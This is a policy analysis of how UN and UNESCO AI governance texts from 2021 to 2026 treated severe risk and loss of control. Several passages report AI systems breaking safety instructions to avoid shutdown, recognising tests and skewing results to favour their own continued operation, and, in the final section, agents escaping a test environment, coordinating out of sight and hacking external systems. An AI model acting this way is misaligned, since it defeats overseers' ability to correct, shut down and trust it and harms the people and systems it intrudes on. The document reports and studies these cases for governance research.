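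Observers reported disputes over other subjects. The DNS Research Federation, which studies internet infrastructure, found that negotiators had reworked passages on internet governance by late August. Financing was a key point throughout the talks, according to *Global Digital Compact* (2025) by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. The Compact's adoption remained in doubt until late, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*. With so much else unsettled, a government that cared about early warning had reason to stop pressing for it. If one did so for that reason, it would be crowding out in the strict sense, but it would take a negotiator's account to establish that this happened.

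### What survived from the advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, and its proposals included an international scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out only days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. Negotiators had known the interim report since December 2023, so the final report and the Compact developed at the same time.

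| Proposal in the final report | Counterpart in the Compact |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | The Scientific Panel |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | The Global Dialogue |
| Exchange for AI standards | A call on standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | Encouragement of partnerships, with no network |
| Global fund for AI | A request for financing options |
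| Global framework for AI data | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal on a wider digital office |

The Panel and the Dialogue, which are for study and discussion, survived nearly intact. The proposals that would have cost more or set rules survived only in weaker forms. None of the seven proposals was specifically about severe risk, and the advisory body stopped short of recommending an AI agency with powers to inspect or enforce, so the Assembly had no strong proposal on severe risk from its own advisers to reject.

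### Seven versions of the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue

The talks on resolution 79/325 took seven months. Delegates read the zero draft five times and the first revision three times, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The main changes were these:

| Version, 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | The Panel would look ahead and offer "early warnings" |
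| Zero draft, 19 March | Early warnings disappeared; the Panel would assess "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" |
| Revision 1, 15 May | "Capabilities" disappeared; the Panel's annual report would draw on existing research; states would prepare a declaration on AI governance |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Reports became "non-prescriptive"; a chapter in the review of the Compact replaced the declaration |
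| Revision 3, 24 June | An explicit military exclusion appeared; capacity-building gained detail; open-source AI became a topic; a resolution replaced the chapter |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The military exclusion extended to the work of the Panel and the Dialogue; a declaration replaced the resolution |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings" replaced the declaration |

The idea of early warning failed twice in two years. It appeared in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what states had raised in consultations, but it was dropped before delegates began reading a draft. A lack of negotiating time cannot explain its removal. This matters because an annual report may miss a dangerous capability that appears a month after publication. Nobody has asked the Panel to give early warnings, although it can still issue thematic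 briefs when it considers them necessary.

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked for one of the changes. It wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would not carry out new research (ICC, 2025), and the next revision had the Panel synthesise existing work. This may be a coincidence, because governments could have wanted the same thing. The chamber also suggested that the Panel use information from the AI safety institutes, which would have brought in people who test for severe risk, but the adopted resolution does not mention the institutes.

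Developing countries had a clearer influence. Global Partners Digital reported in June that the G-77 and China could not support revision 2 and wanted more help for developing countries. In revision 2, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) of 4 June, the item on this subject read only "capacity gaps". The third revision, three weeks later, expanded the item to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and added a paragraph on capacity-building across the UN system.

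Much of the new wording came from the Compact and China's 2024 resolution, both of which the Assembly had already adopted. The explicit military exclusion in revision 3 repeats a clause of that resolution almost word for word. Supporters of capacity-building and of the exclusion could therefore reuse agreed language, but the UN texts contained none that supporters of severe-risk provisions could use. The item on safe AI kept the same wording from revision 2 to adoption, so the added text on capacity-building did not visibly shrink it, though by then the item contained little that could be cut.

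The planned statement on AI governance also became weaker. Revision 1 called for states to prepare a declaration for the Assembly to adopt, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by the civil society alliance CADE. The plan changed in each of the next three drafts. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision still provided for negotiations on a declaration when the facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put it under silence procedure for about a day. The text the Assembly adopted five weeks later provides only for consultations on "common understandings", whereas a negotiated declaration would have created agreed language, strong or weak.

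### What the Assembly asked the two bodies to do

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they must:

1. disclose any conflicts of interest
2. review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI
3. publish one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it
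4. present that report at the Global Dialogue
5. answer to the Assembly in discussions up to twice a year.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly has since appointed all 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

This mandate scores 3 for COMMITMENT because it gives a named body a regular task that includes assessing risk. It does not tell the Panel which risks to study, so the experts may write about biological weapons or loss of control without government approval of the wording. The International AI Safety Report is written under a similar arrangement. The experts could also spend the year on jobs and languages. The military exclusion bars them from assessing AI in nuclear command, however strong the evidence.

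The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. The Assembly gave it seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- compatibility between national approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

If a two-day meeting of eight-hour days gave each topic equal time, safety would get a little over two hours. The time need not be equal, because the two co-chairs choose the main topics. They also write the summary, which, like any chair's summary, does not need every government's approval. They have some of the discretion of a summit host, and new co-chairs take over for each meeting. The business chamber welcomed non-binding results because participants could compare practices instead of arguing over wording.

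Both bodies are more likely to last than a phrase in a summit declaration. The Panel must report every year, and the Dialogue already had meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. But their staff must come from the UN's existing resources, and other support depends on voluntary contributions. The Assembly may decide on their future when it reviews the Compact in its 2027–28 session. Capacity-building gives many developing countries a reason to defend them then. Broad agendas are supposed to protect severe-risk provisions in this way, but here these countries would be defending a body that could work on severe risk but has no duty to do so.

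### Votes on military AI

The Assembly voted on military AI in separate resolutions. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, although Russia and North Korea opposed it. A year later it adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it.

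A majority could therefore vote to keep a mention of a severe risk in a UN text over the objections of the states most able to cause it. The vote did not win over the two governments with the largest nuclear arsenals, whose cooperation would matter most.

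## What did the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance say about severe risk?

The Scientific Panel that advised the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, warned of loss of control and "catastrophic outcomes". The Dialogue's co-chairs did not include severe risk among the four areas of agreement they drew from the meeting. The Dialogue does not negotiate a text, so no government could veto a sentence. Vetoes therefore explain little about this omission, though they may explain weak wording in consensus declarations.

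| Stage in 2026 | Who chose the words | Treatment of severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation, closed 30 April | Organisations and individuals, in 1,532 submissions | Part of a broad option on safe AI |
| Panel's preliminary report, 1 July | 40 experts | Catastrophic harm, misuse and loss of control |
| Session on safe AI, 7 July | Governments and other speakers | Raised by a few speakers, none of them from a government |
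| Areas of convergence, published by September | Two co-chairs | "Risks" and "harms" in general |

### What the consultation can show

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, began consulting in January. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first and that most others put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

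Neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues give percentages for any group, and a ranking alone doesn't show how large the gaps are. If, for example, 60 governments replied and 45 chose capacity-building, it would rank above safety whether 44 governments chose safety or only ten did. Many could have chosen both, because the questionnaire, reproduced in the OECD's (2026) reply, let respondents pick up to four of the seven topics in resolution 79/325.

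Severe risk was not one of the seven options. The closest was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which also covers ordinary product safety, so the result can't show how many respondents wanted action on severe risk.

The respondents also selected themselves. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, noted that civil society sent the largest share of submissions and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. That is unusually wide participation for a forum on AI, but the answers give the views of only the people and organisations that chose to write in, and more submissions would not correct for this.

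With those limits, the split is what one would expect if most governments have no frontier developer to restrain. In principle it leaves room for issue linkage, such as supporting a capacity-building fund in return for a severe-risk provision. But the groups that put safety first have no vote in the General Assembly, so governments that share their priorities would have to make that trade for them.

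The co-chairs grouped the seven topics into four sessions. They put safe AI in the same session as interoperability, which means making different countries' rules and tests work together. A draft programme described in IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* already combined the two while the call for submissions was open, so the responses did not cause the combination. Aneja and Gupta criticised the order of the sessions, which put the opportunities of AI and access to it before safety and human rights. In their view, this order reflected an assumption that more access to AI is always desirable.

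### The Panel's warning

The Panel published its findings five days before the Dialogue opened. One member, Melahat Bilge Demirköz, said the work had taken three months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
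- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Severe risk is not a domain of its own, but it has a prominent place in the executive summary and in a section on AI agents. The experts' case about loss of control runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are giving AI agents more freedom to act, so people oversee fewer of their steps.
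2. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
3. Leading models are getting better at recognising tests, and can produce misleading results that favour their continued operation.
4. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that people can control the model in use.
5. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control harder still.

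Laboratory tests show that a system can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The Panel added that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating, and that there is no scientific guarantee that they will obey. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, described this as a warning that there were "no guarantees" against catastrophic harm. Neither statement estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

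The Panel expected that advanced AI might let novices do harm in fields from fraud and cyberattacks to biotechnology. It also described a conflict between safety and access. Countries can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers, and no foreign company can withdraw them. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer has almost no means of preventing misuse. The Panel judged that developers have much more control over closed models, though still not enough. A government that wants open models for development therefore has a direct interest in how dangerous those models become, which a text on safety alone might never mention.

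The experts said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Evidence is hard to get partly because models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests have become too easy to separate a capable model from a better one. Companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and governments mostly see the data that companies choose to share. The Panel suggested more realistic tests, better ways to examine what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

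This dilemma is also a reason to have the early warnings that negotiators twice removed from their plans for the Panel. Tanner and colleagues list three thematic briefs planned before the next annual report. Their topics are the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The last could deal with frontier AI, but none is specifically about severe risk.

The Panel called its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, believed that recommendations would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence. The experts still came close to making some. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action", and that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should help ensure that society does not build systems with "a potential for catastrophic harm", but they proposed no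 threshold or ban to achieve this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was freer to draw a conclusion, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

The report scores 3 for CONTENT, compared with 1 for each of the General Assembly's four main AI texts. It scores only 1 for COMMITMENT, because the experts can recognise a need for action but cannot promise it on behalf of governments. The Panel covered at least as many subjects as the Assembly had, so breadth alone does not crowd severe risk out of a document. The difference is more likely due to the experts not needing government approval.

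That freedom is in dispute. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues wrote in the title of an 8 July commentary for Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had moderated a discussion at the Dialogue's safety session the day before. The Panel says it had full discretion over the content, but its own statement cannot settle the matter. The declarations of interest that resolution 79/325 requires from members would be better evidence.

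The report represents a "broad consensus" among members from countries including China, Russia, Iran and the United States, but no member had to endorse every sentence, so membership does not show that someone agreed with the passage on loss of control. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which reached similar conclusions, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between entirely separate groups would be.

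### Who raised severe risk in Geneva

UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a preview of the meeting, asked whether AI could benefit humanity without causing catastrophic harm. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety session with Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora. Finlay recalled that at the opening the day before, Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said safety had been at the top of Guterres's list of four things to get right.

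The United Nations' *FAQ* lists initiatives that Guterres announced or pressed for, none of them mainly about severe risk or frontier AI: a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, a global AI fund and an environmental transparency scheme.

The session on safe AI lasted nearly three hours, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. A facilitator from the UN's intellectual property agency opened it by comparing national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work together through adapters. Most speakers also focused on making national rules work together. Bogantes Zamora proposed "minimal viable interoperability", beginning with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. This work could help with severe risk, because regulators who use the same categories can warn one another about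 a dangerous model, but it can go on for years without anyone deciding which dangers matter most.

The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report gave the most direct account of severe risk. The writer said that AI might help people carry out attacks with biological weapons, and that keeping powerful agents under human control was "an urgent and persistent problem" that could end in catastrophic harm. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, warned that agents could do severe harm before anyone could intervene, and called for red lines and shared standards. Finlay asked for precaution against "the most severe risks", in a sentence that also covered children.

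Ten governments took the floor, including Latvia and Ethiopia, and none named biological weapons or loss of control. France came closest when its delegate said that some models had been withdrawn as too dangerous for anyone to use, and called for independent evaluation of models before release. When Brazil insisted on human control, it meant control over decisions about jobs, credit and public services. The UK minister Seema Malhotra, who spoke on a panel, described British work on frontier AI risks without naming any of the risks, then discussed AI tools in African languages.

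Qinghua Lu, a member of the Scientific Panel, made the more specific proposal that nobody should be allowed to deploy a system if its risk exceeded a threshold set by government. Two years earlier, ministers at Seoul had planned to develop thresholds, but nobody in Geneva took on the task.

Some speakers contested the meaning of "safe". Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS said that people instinctively "reach for catastrophic risk" when they hear the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but that the most widespread harm was already here, in fake images and voices that leave people unable to tell what is real. Gregory urged the co-chairs to read the topic broadly. Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and companies were defining safety for everybody else, and argued that a country unable to test a model has to trust other people's assurances.

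Gregory's argument fits the crowding-out claim, because it competes for attention within the same session and under the same term. Pakistan's argument could support the opposing claim, that a broad agenda makes attention to catastrophic risk last. If capacity-building includes the skills to test frontier models, one programme can serve both a government that wants independence and one that fears a catastrophe. Pakistan itself did not connect capacity-building to severe risk.

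Speakers had only a few minutes each, so they had to leave most subjects out. The pairing with interoperability probably mattered more than the length of the Dialogue's agenda, since delegations had prepared for a session with "interoperability" in its title. Ten speeches are a small sample, but *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which examined written national statements, also found little about where governments might act to keep AI from threatening peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology.

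According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, and a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Their account is more exact than that of Aneja and Gupta, who described the United States as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. The country with the most frontier developers was present, but without a senior official who could have responded to the Panel's warning.

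Total attendance is also uncertain. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. EJIL: Talk! gives nearly 170 states and the same number of participants, citing the UN's FAQ. The FAQ now gives 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, so the UN probably revised its count. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats the lower figures, which are safer to use. Some accounts give 193, which is the number of states entitled to attend.

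### Four areas of convergence

The co-chairs published their summary by September. They identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- **Opportunities:** AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- **Divides:** countries differ in computing power, data and skills, so investment and cooperation are essential.
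- **Human rights:** everyone involved must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and in particular protect children from harm.
- **Cooperation:** no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

These four paragraphs score 1 for CONTENT because they mention risks and harms but don't name any catastrophe, and 1 for COMMITMENT because they recognise a need to protect people but don't assign the work to anyone. CADE's short account of the whole summary lists similar themes. But the four areas are only the headline findings, and the summary could record a warning about severe risk elsewhere without presenting it as a point of agreement.

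One explanation is that the co-chairs reported only what nearly everybody supported, but their treatment of human rights counts against a strict version of this. They listed human rights as an area of convergence, even though EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the G-77 and China or in those of Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries that promotes capacity-building. They could likewise have included frontier safety on the basis of the Panel's report and Guterres's speech. That would have been harder to justify, though, because the EU, Australia and Uruguay had explicitly invoked human rights law, while none of the ten governments in the safety session had named a severe risk.

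CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups asked, under the heading of human rights, for the summary to include red lines against mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that enhances CBRN threats. Groups concerned mainly with surveillance and discrimination had thus adopted a demand about severe risk, which is the kind of alliance that defenders of broad agendas expect. None of the five red lines appears in the areas of convergence, so the demand on weapons failed along with the demands about everyday harms.

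### From Geneva to New York

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay wrote in September that Geneva had "handed us the roadmap". They wanted developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, and asked for a formal channel between the Panel's scientists and the Dialogue's "negotiating process". Speakers in the session they led had raised several of these ideas. But the areas of convergence include no thresholds or duty to test, and the UN says in its FAQ that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". The roadmap is better understood as their own programme than as one governments accepted.

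Aneja and Gupta doubted that discussion alone could achieve much. They argued that the UN can bring people together, but that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn their views into enforceable commitments. They also found that it paid little attention to the responsibility of frontier companies and governments for the harms under discussion. They are right about the Dialogue's powers, but it can still have an effect, because later negotiators can use the Panel's findings and the vocabulary that delegates develop. Several participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues gave the meeting some credit because they felt the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that went beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the debate abstract.

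The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its scientific basis will be the Panel's next annual report, which will be the Panel's first comprehensive one, according to a United Nations press release. The new co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They will write the next summary. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers described loss of control in detail, so its diplomats know that wording well, though Cha will serve the whole Assembly, not just South Korea.

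In more than 500 of the written submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue. But participants in the same discussion pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting. The Panel's experts serve for three years, so unless the Assembly extends the mandate, the Panel could still be reporting on severe risk after the Dialogue, which receives its reports, has stopped meeting.

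## What did UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics gain and give up to win universal agreement?

To reach agreement on AI ethics, UNESCO's member states gave up most of the ways to hold one another to the text, but they kept its wording on safety and in places strengthened it. The experts' draft contained no provision on severe risk for them to give up. Governments adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit. It covers more subjects than any of the summit declarations, and countries still carry out a national assessment based on it. It is therefore a useful test of whether a broad text lasts and which of its provisions last with it.

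### From 24 experts to 193 governments

UNESCO's General Conference asked for the recommendation in November 2019 and wanted it within two years. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describe the stages:

1. In spring 2020, 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions wrote a first version.
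2. That summer the public sent more than 800 responses online, and about 1,000 people took part in regional meetings and workshops. The exercise produced more than 50,000 comments.
3. In September the experts sent governments a revised draft, and 48 member states commented in writing.
4. Between April and June 2021, 102 member states negotiated over the text.
5. On 23 November 2021 the General Conference adopted it.

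All 193 member states agreed to the recommendation, according to Kaushik (2021). The United States, home to the most frontier AI developers, was not a member at the time and attended the negotiations only as an observer. It therefore had no veto, but it also had not accepted the text.

The first five-day session covered only a small part of the draft, so governments held three weeks of informal consultations. They discussed more than 300 amendments in a little over 40 hours, an average of about eight minutes each, although some paragraphs took many hours. To keep the talks moving, the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, accepted only amendments that were important, concerned the substance and did not repeat earlier debates. By the June session, he also refused amendments that governments had not already submitted. This protected the draft from late challenges, but it would also have stopped a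 government from raising a new danger at that stage.

UNESCO's rapporteur recorded disputes over gender, privacy, sanctions, the right to development and the relationship between ethics and law, but no proposal about catastrophic harm or loss of control. Outside critics also focused on other issues. Global Partners Digital (2021), for example, considered the April draft an improvement but objected that it left the relationship between ethics and human rights unclear. If nobody was asking for the recommendation to address severe risk, other subjects can hardly have crowded it out.

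### The clauses closest to severe risk

The adopted text, published as UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has 141 paragraphs. Several could apply to a catastrophe, but none mentions one. The word "existential" appears once, in a sentence about humanity's dependence on the natural environment.

Under the recommendation's principle of safety and security, "unwanted harms" and vulnerabilities to attack should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated" throughout a system's life. This is strong language, but the only remedy in the same paragraph is better, privacy-protecting access to good training data. Better data may help a hospital system that misreads scans, but it does little to stop somebody from using a capable model to design a pathogen.

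The principle of proportionality calls for risk assessment and preventive measures wherever AI might harm people, society or the environment. It also reserves the final decision for a human if its effects could be irreversible or hard to reverse, or if it is a life-and-death decision. A separate paragraph on human oversight adds that "as a rule", people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. These clauses could cover an autonomous weapon or an AI system that runs a power grid, but they apply equally to AI used in one patient's treatment.

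The paragraph on oversight comes closest to addressing loss of control, stating that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". But this is a rule for people deciding how much to delegate, and it does not deal with loss of control because it assumes they can take control back. Even the passage on the long term is about the possibility that AI will unsettle people's sense of their own agency and worth, not about loss of control.

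The policy section of the recommendation is the most useful part for addressing severe risk. Under it, governments and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety" and support research into safety and security risks. Such a standard could include a limit on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, similar to the thresholds ministers planned at Seoul. But no particular body is responsible for writing it, and there is no deadline.

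The clause on social scoring and mass surveillance is more definite, since it opposes both uses of AI outright. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* described it as a ban, though a recommendation cannot impose one. UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos told the newspaper that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights, but did not name any country or company that used them. The clause does not define either practice, so a government can accept it and still deny that it applies to its own programme.

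### Stronger words, weaker duties

A comparison of the experts' draft of September 2020 with the adopted text shows changes in both directions.

| Subject | Experts' draft | Adopted text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weight | States apply the provisions | States apply them "on a voluntary basis" | Weaker |
| Duty to respect the principles | States and others "must" | States and others "should" | Weaker |
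| International law | States should develop a legal framework for cooperation | Omitted | Weaker |
| Comparison of countries | UNESCO could publish a comparative index | Omitted | Weaker |
| Military uses | "Weaponization" listed as an ethical issue | "Dual use" listed instead | Unclear |
| Human decisions | Final human say over life and death | Also over irreversible effects | Stronger |
| Surveillance | No clause | No AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Stronger |
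| Tests | States could set up testing centres | Developers and others should test systems that may threaten human rights before release | Stronger |

"Dual use" may suit severe risk better than "weaponization", though it sounds milder, because it can cover a civilian model that helps someone make a weapon. A bigger obstacle to addressing severe risk is that the Recommendation is limited to issues "within UNESCO's mandate", a phrase that was not in the experts' draft. During the negotiations, a majority rejected wording against sanctions because it raised matters of international law and security outside that mandate. A government that did not want UNESCO to discuss biological weapons could make the same argument. Its opponents could reply that UNESCO's constitution commits it to peace and security, as the Recommendation's preamble notes.

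Delegates also disliked long lists because they thought any list would leave something out and would soon be outdated as the technology changed. That was reasonable in 2021, when a list of hazards might well have omitted models that copy themselves. But a reader of the recommendation has to argue that a general phrase includes a particular danger, which the Hiroshima Code of Conduct names for developers.

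The rapporteur's account explains some of the changes. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought them unnecessary because the text was not binding, but agreed to add them. The Recommendation's next paragraph covered the role of business, and delegates decided not to weaken it much, partly because they had just accepted Russia's phrase. A large majority also refused to make a paragraph on open data subject to domestic law, as Russia and Iran wanted, because the Recommendation was not binding and so did not need to be diluted.

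Governments bargained by accepting a weaker duty to act in return for firmer wording. This differs from the issue linkage that defenders of broad agendas describe, in which governments trade one subject for another. The rapporteur did not record who proposed the clause on surveillance or the stronger clauses on human decisions, so it is not certain that the same bargain produced them.

The first version that UNESCO (2020) put out for consultation already included the qualification that dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation". Experts had written this qualification, and governments widened it to "innovation and development" in the adopted text.

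The Recommendation scores 1 for CONTENT. Its references to irreversible effects and to life and death are stronger than the word "safe", but it doesn't connect them to large-scale harm. It scores 3 for COMMITMENT because UNESCO undertook to help states develop a method of ethical impact assessment, which includes tests before release. That score is generous, because the firm commitment is UNESCO's rather than the states' and the tests are for systems that may threaten human rights. Breadth is 11 if each policy area counts as one subject, and would be closer to 20 if the principles were also counted.

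The low CONTENT score is weak evidence against broad agendas. Governments adopted the text a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers had already warned about loss of control for years, but governments did not take up the subject together until 2023. Between the experts' draft and the final text, the number of policy areas rose from ten to eleven and the wording on safety became stronger.

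### An assessment of countries, not of models

The Recommendation's best-known product is the readiness assessment, which governments use to find out how prepared they are to put the principles into practice. It would have had a weaker basis if Russia had succeeded in having UNESCO offer both the readiness assessment and the impact assessment only "upon request". Russia also thought it was premature to include such a long section on monitoring. The chair would not accept new amendments, and other delegates pointed out that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". Many also defended the assessments as the kind of capacity-building that UNESCO normally does.

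UNESCO's staff developed the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) by turning the aspects of readiness listed in the Recommendation into more concrete indicators, with guidance from outside experts, according to a summary of the methodology. In Chile, UNESCO completed the assessment in about a year, working with the government and a consultancy. It consulted more than 300 experts, civil society representatives and members of the public, and recommended changes to the national AI policy.

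At least six countries have completed an assessment, including Chile, Cambodia, El Salvador, India and Bahrain. Bahrain was the second Gulf state to do so, according to MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* (2025). The total may be much higher. New countries are still joining, and Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

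According to MEA Tech Watch, the assessment measures governance, regulation, culture, education, economic conditions and technological infrastructure. Severe risk is not a separate area, though a question about it would fit under governance or regulation. The reported findings concern more ordinary matters. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that the country is working on data protection and cybersecurity laws and has no finished national AI strategy. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the assessors praised El Salvador's data protection and cybersecurity laws.

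UNESCO and the Indian government launched India's AI readiness report at the New Delhi summit, so work that began with the 2021 recommendation had a place there. The report drew on more than 600 people and examined governance, the workforce and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

Even with better questions, the assessment would be an awkward tool for severe risk because it examines a country's laws and institutions. It can show that a government has no agency able to test a frontier model, but not what the model can do. Tests for dangerous capabilities would fit more naturally in the ethical impact assessment, which looks at a particular AI system before and during its use.

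### Riyadh in September 2026

UNESCO has also held a regular Global Forum on the Ethics of AI since 2022. The fourth met in Riyadh in mid-September 2026, the same month that AI company heads called for slower development. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, told the opening session that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Regnér and the Saudi co-host proposed closer cooperation, fair participation and putting principles into practice as remedies. Xinhua's report of the opening does not mention frontier AI.

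More than 60 ministers and other representatives attended the forum, and a closed ministerial meeting led to a joint statement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) presented the statement as a call for cooperation on ethics. The Saudi Press Agency said the forum raised questions about where human responsibility begins and ends, who bears the consequences of an algorithm's decisions, and how to balance innovation with protection (quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Riyadh, Global Dialogue Advances Toward a Responsible AI Future*, 2026). Those questions could lead to a discussion of loss of control. The reports mention no such discussion, but they are short and may have missed one, so they are only modest evidence that ministers kept to UNESCO's usual subjects.

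### Lasting machinery with its original subjects

Defenders of broad agendas can fairly say that the Recommendation has lasted. Five years after adoption, governments still volunteer for assessments and send ministers to the forum. The work offers developing countries practical help, which gives them a reason to protect it. UNESCO could also add severe risk to this work without reopening the text. The list of aspects of readiness ends with "other dimensions", the text has no fixed definition of AI, and governments wrote that their measures should take account of "shifts in technologies". Other forums can reuse the agreed clauses on irreversible effects and testable safety, and General Assembly resolutions already cite the Recommendation.

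The subjects that have lasted so far are mainly those in the original text. UNESCO's staff derived the indicators from a list that governments approved in 2021, so a danger missing from the list had no obvious way into the indicators. Each country report then gives ministries more work on data protection, skills and strategy, and officials in those fields have good reason to ask for more. The network of AI safety institutes shows that a standing body can preserve a provision on severe risk, but such a body cannot be expected to add one if the original text lacks it.

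The evidence fits this second account better. UNESCO could have added severe risk to its work at any time since 2021, but descriptions of its country reports and of the Riyadh forum give no sign that it has. Even if it did, the effect would be limited because the whole arrangement is voluntary. UNESCO assesses only countries that request it, and governments with frontier developers don't have to. The United States will soon no longer be a UNESCO member.

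## Which texts named loss of control again in late 2026, and who signed them?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes both incidents as part of the background to that autumn's debates.

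Severe risk returned to international texts within weeks. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission demanded human control of frontier AI. In November, nine governments and nine companies explicitly named loss of control in the Paris Call, and a summit in Barbados linked the subject to computing power for poorer countries. Neither the United States nor China appears among the first signatories of the September text or the Paris Call.

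| Text (2026) | Issued or first signed by | Breadth | CONTENT | COMMITMENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September) | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Paris Call (9 November) | 9 governments and 9 companies | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bridgetown Call to Action (23 November) | The summit as a whole | 2 | 3 | 1 |

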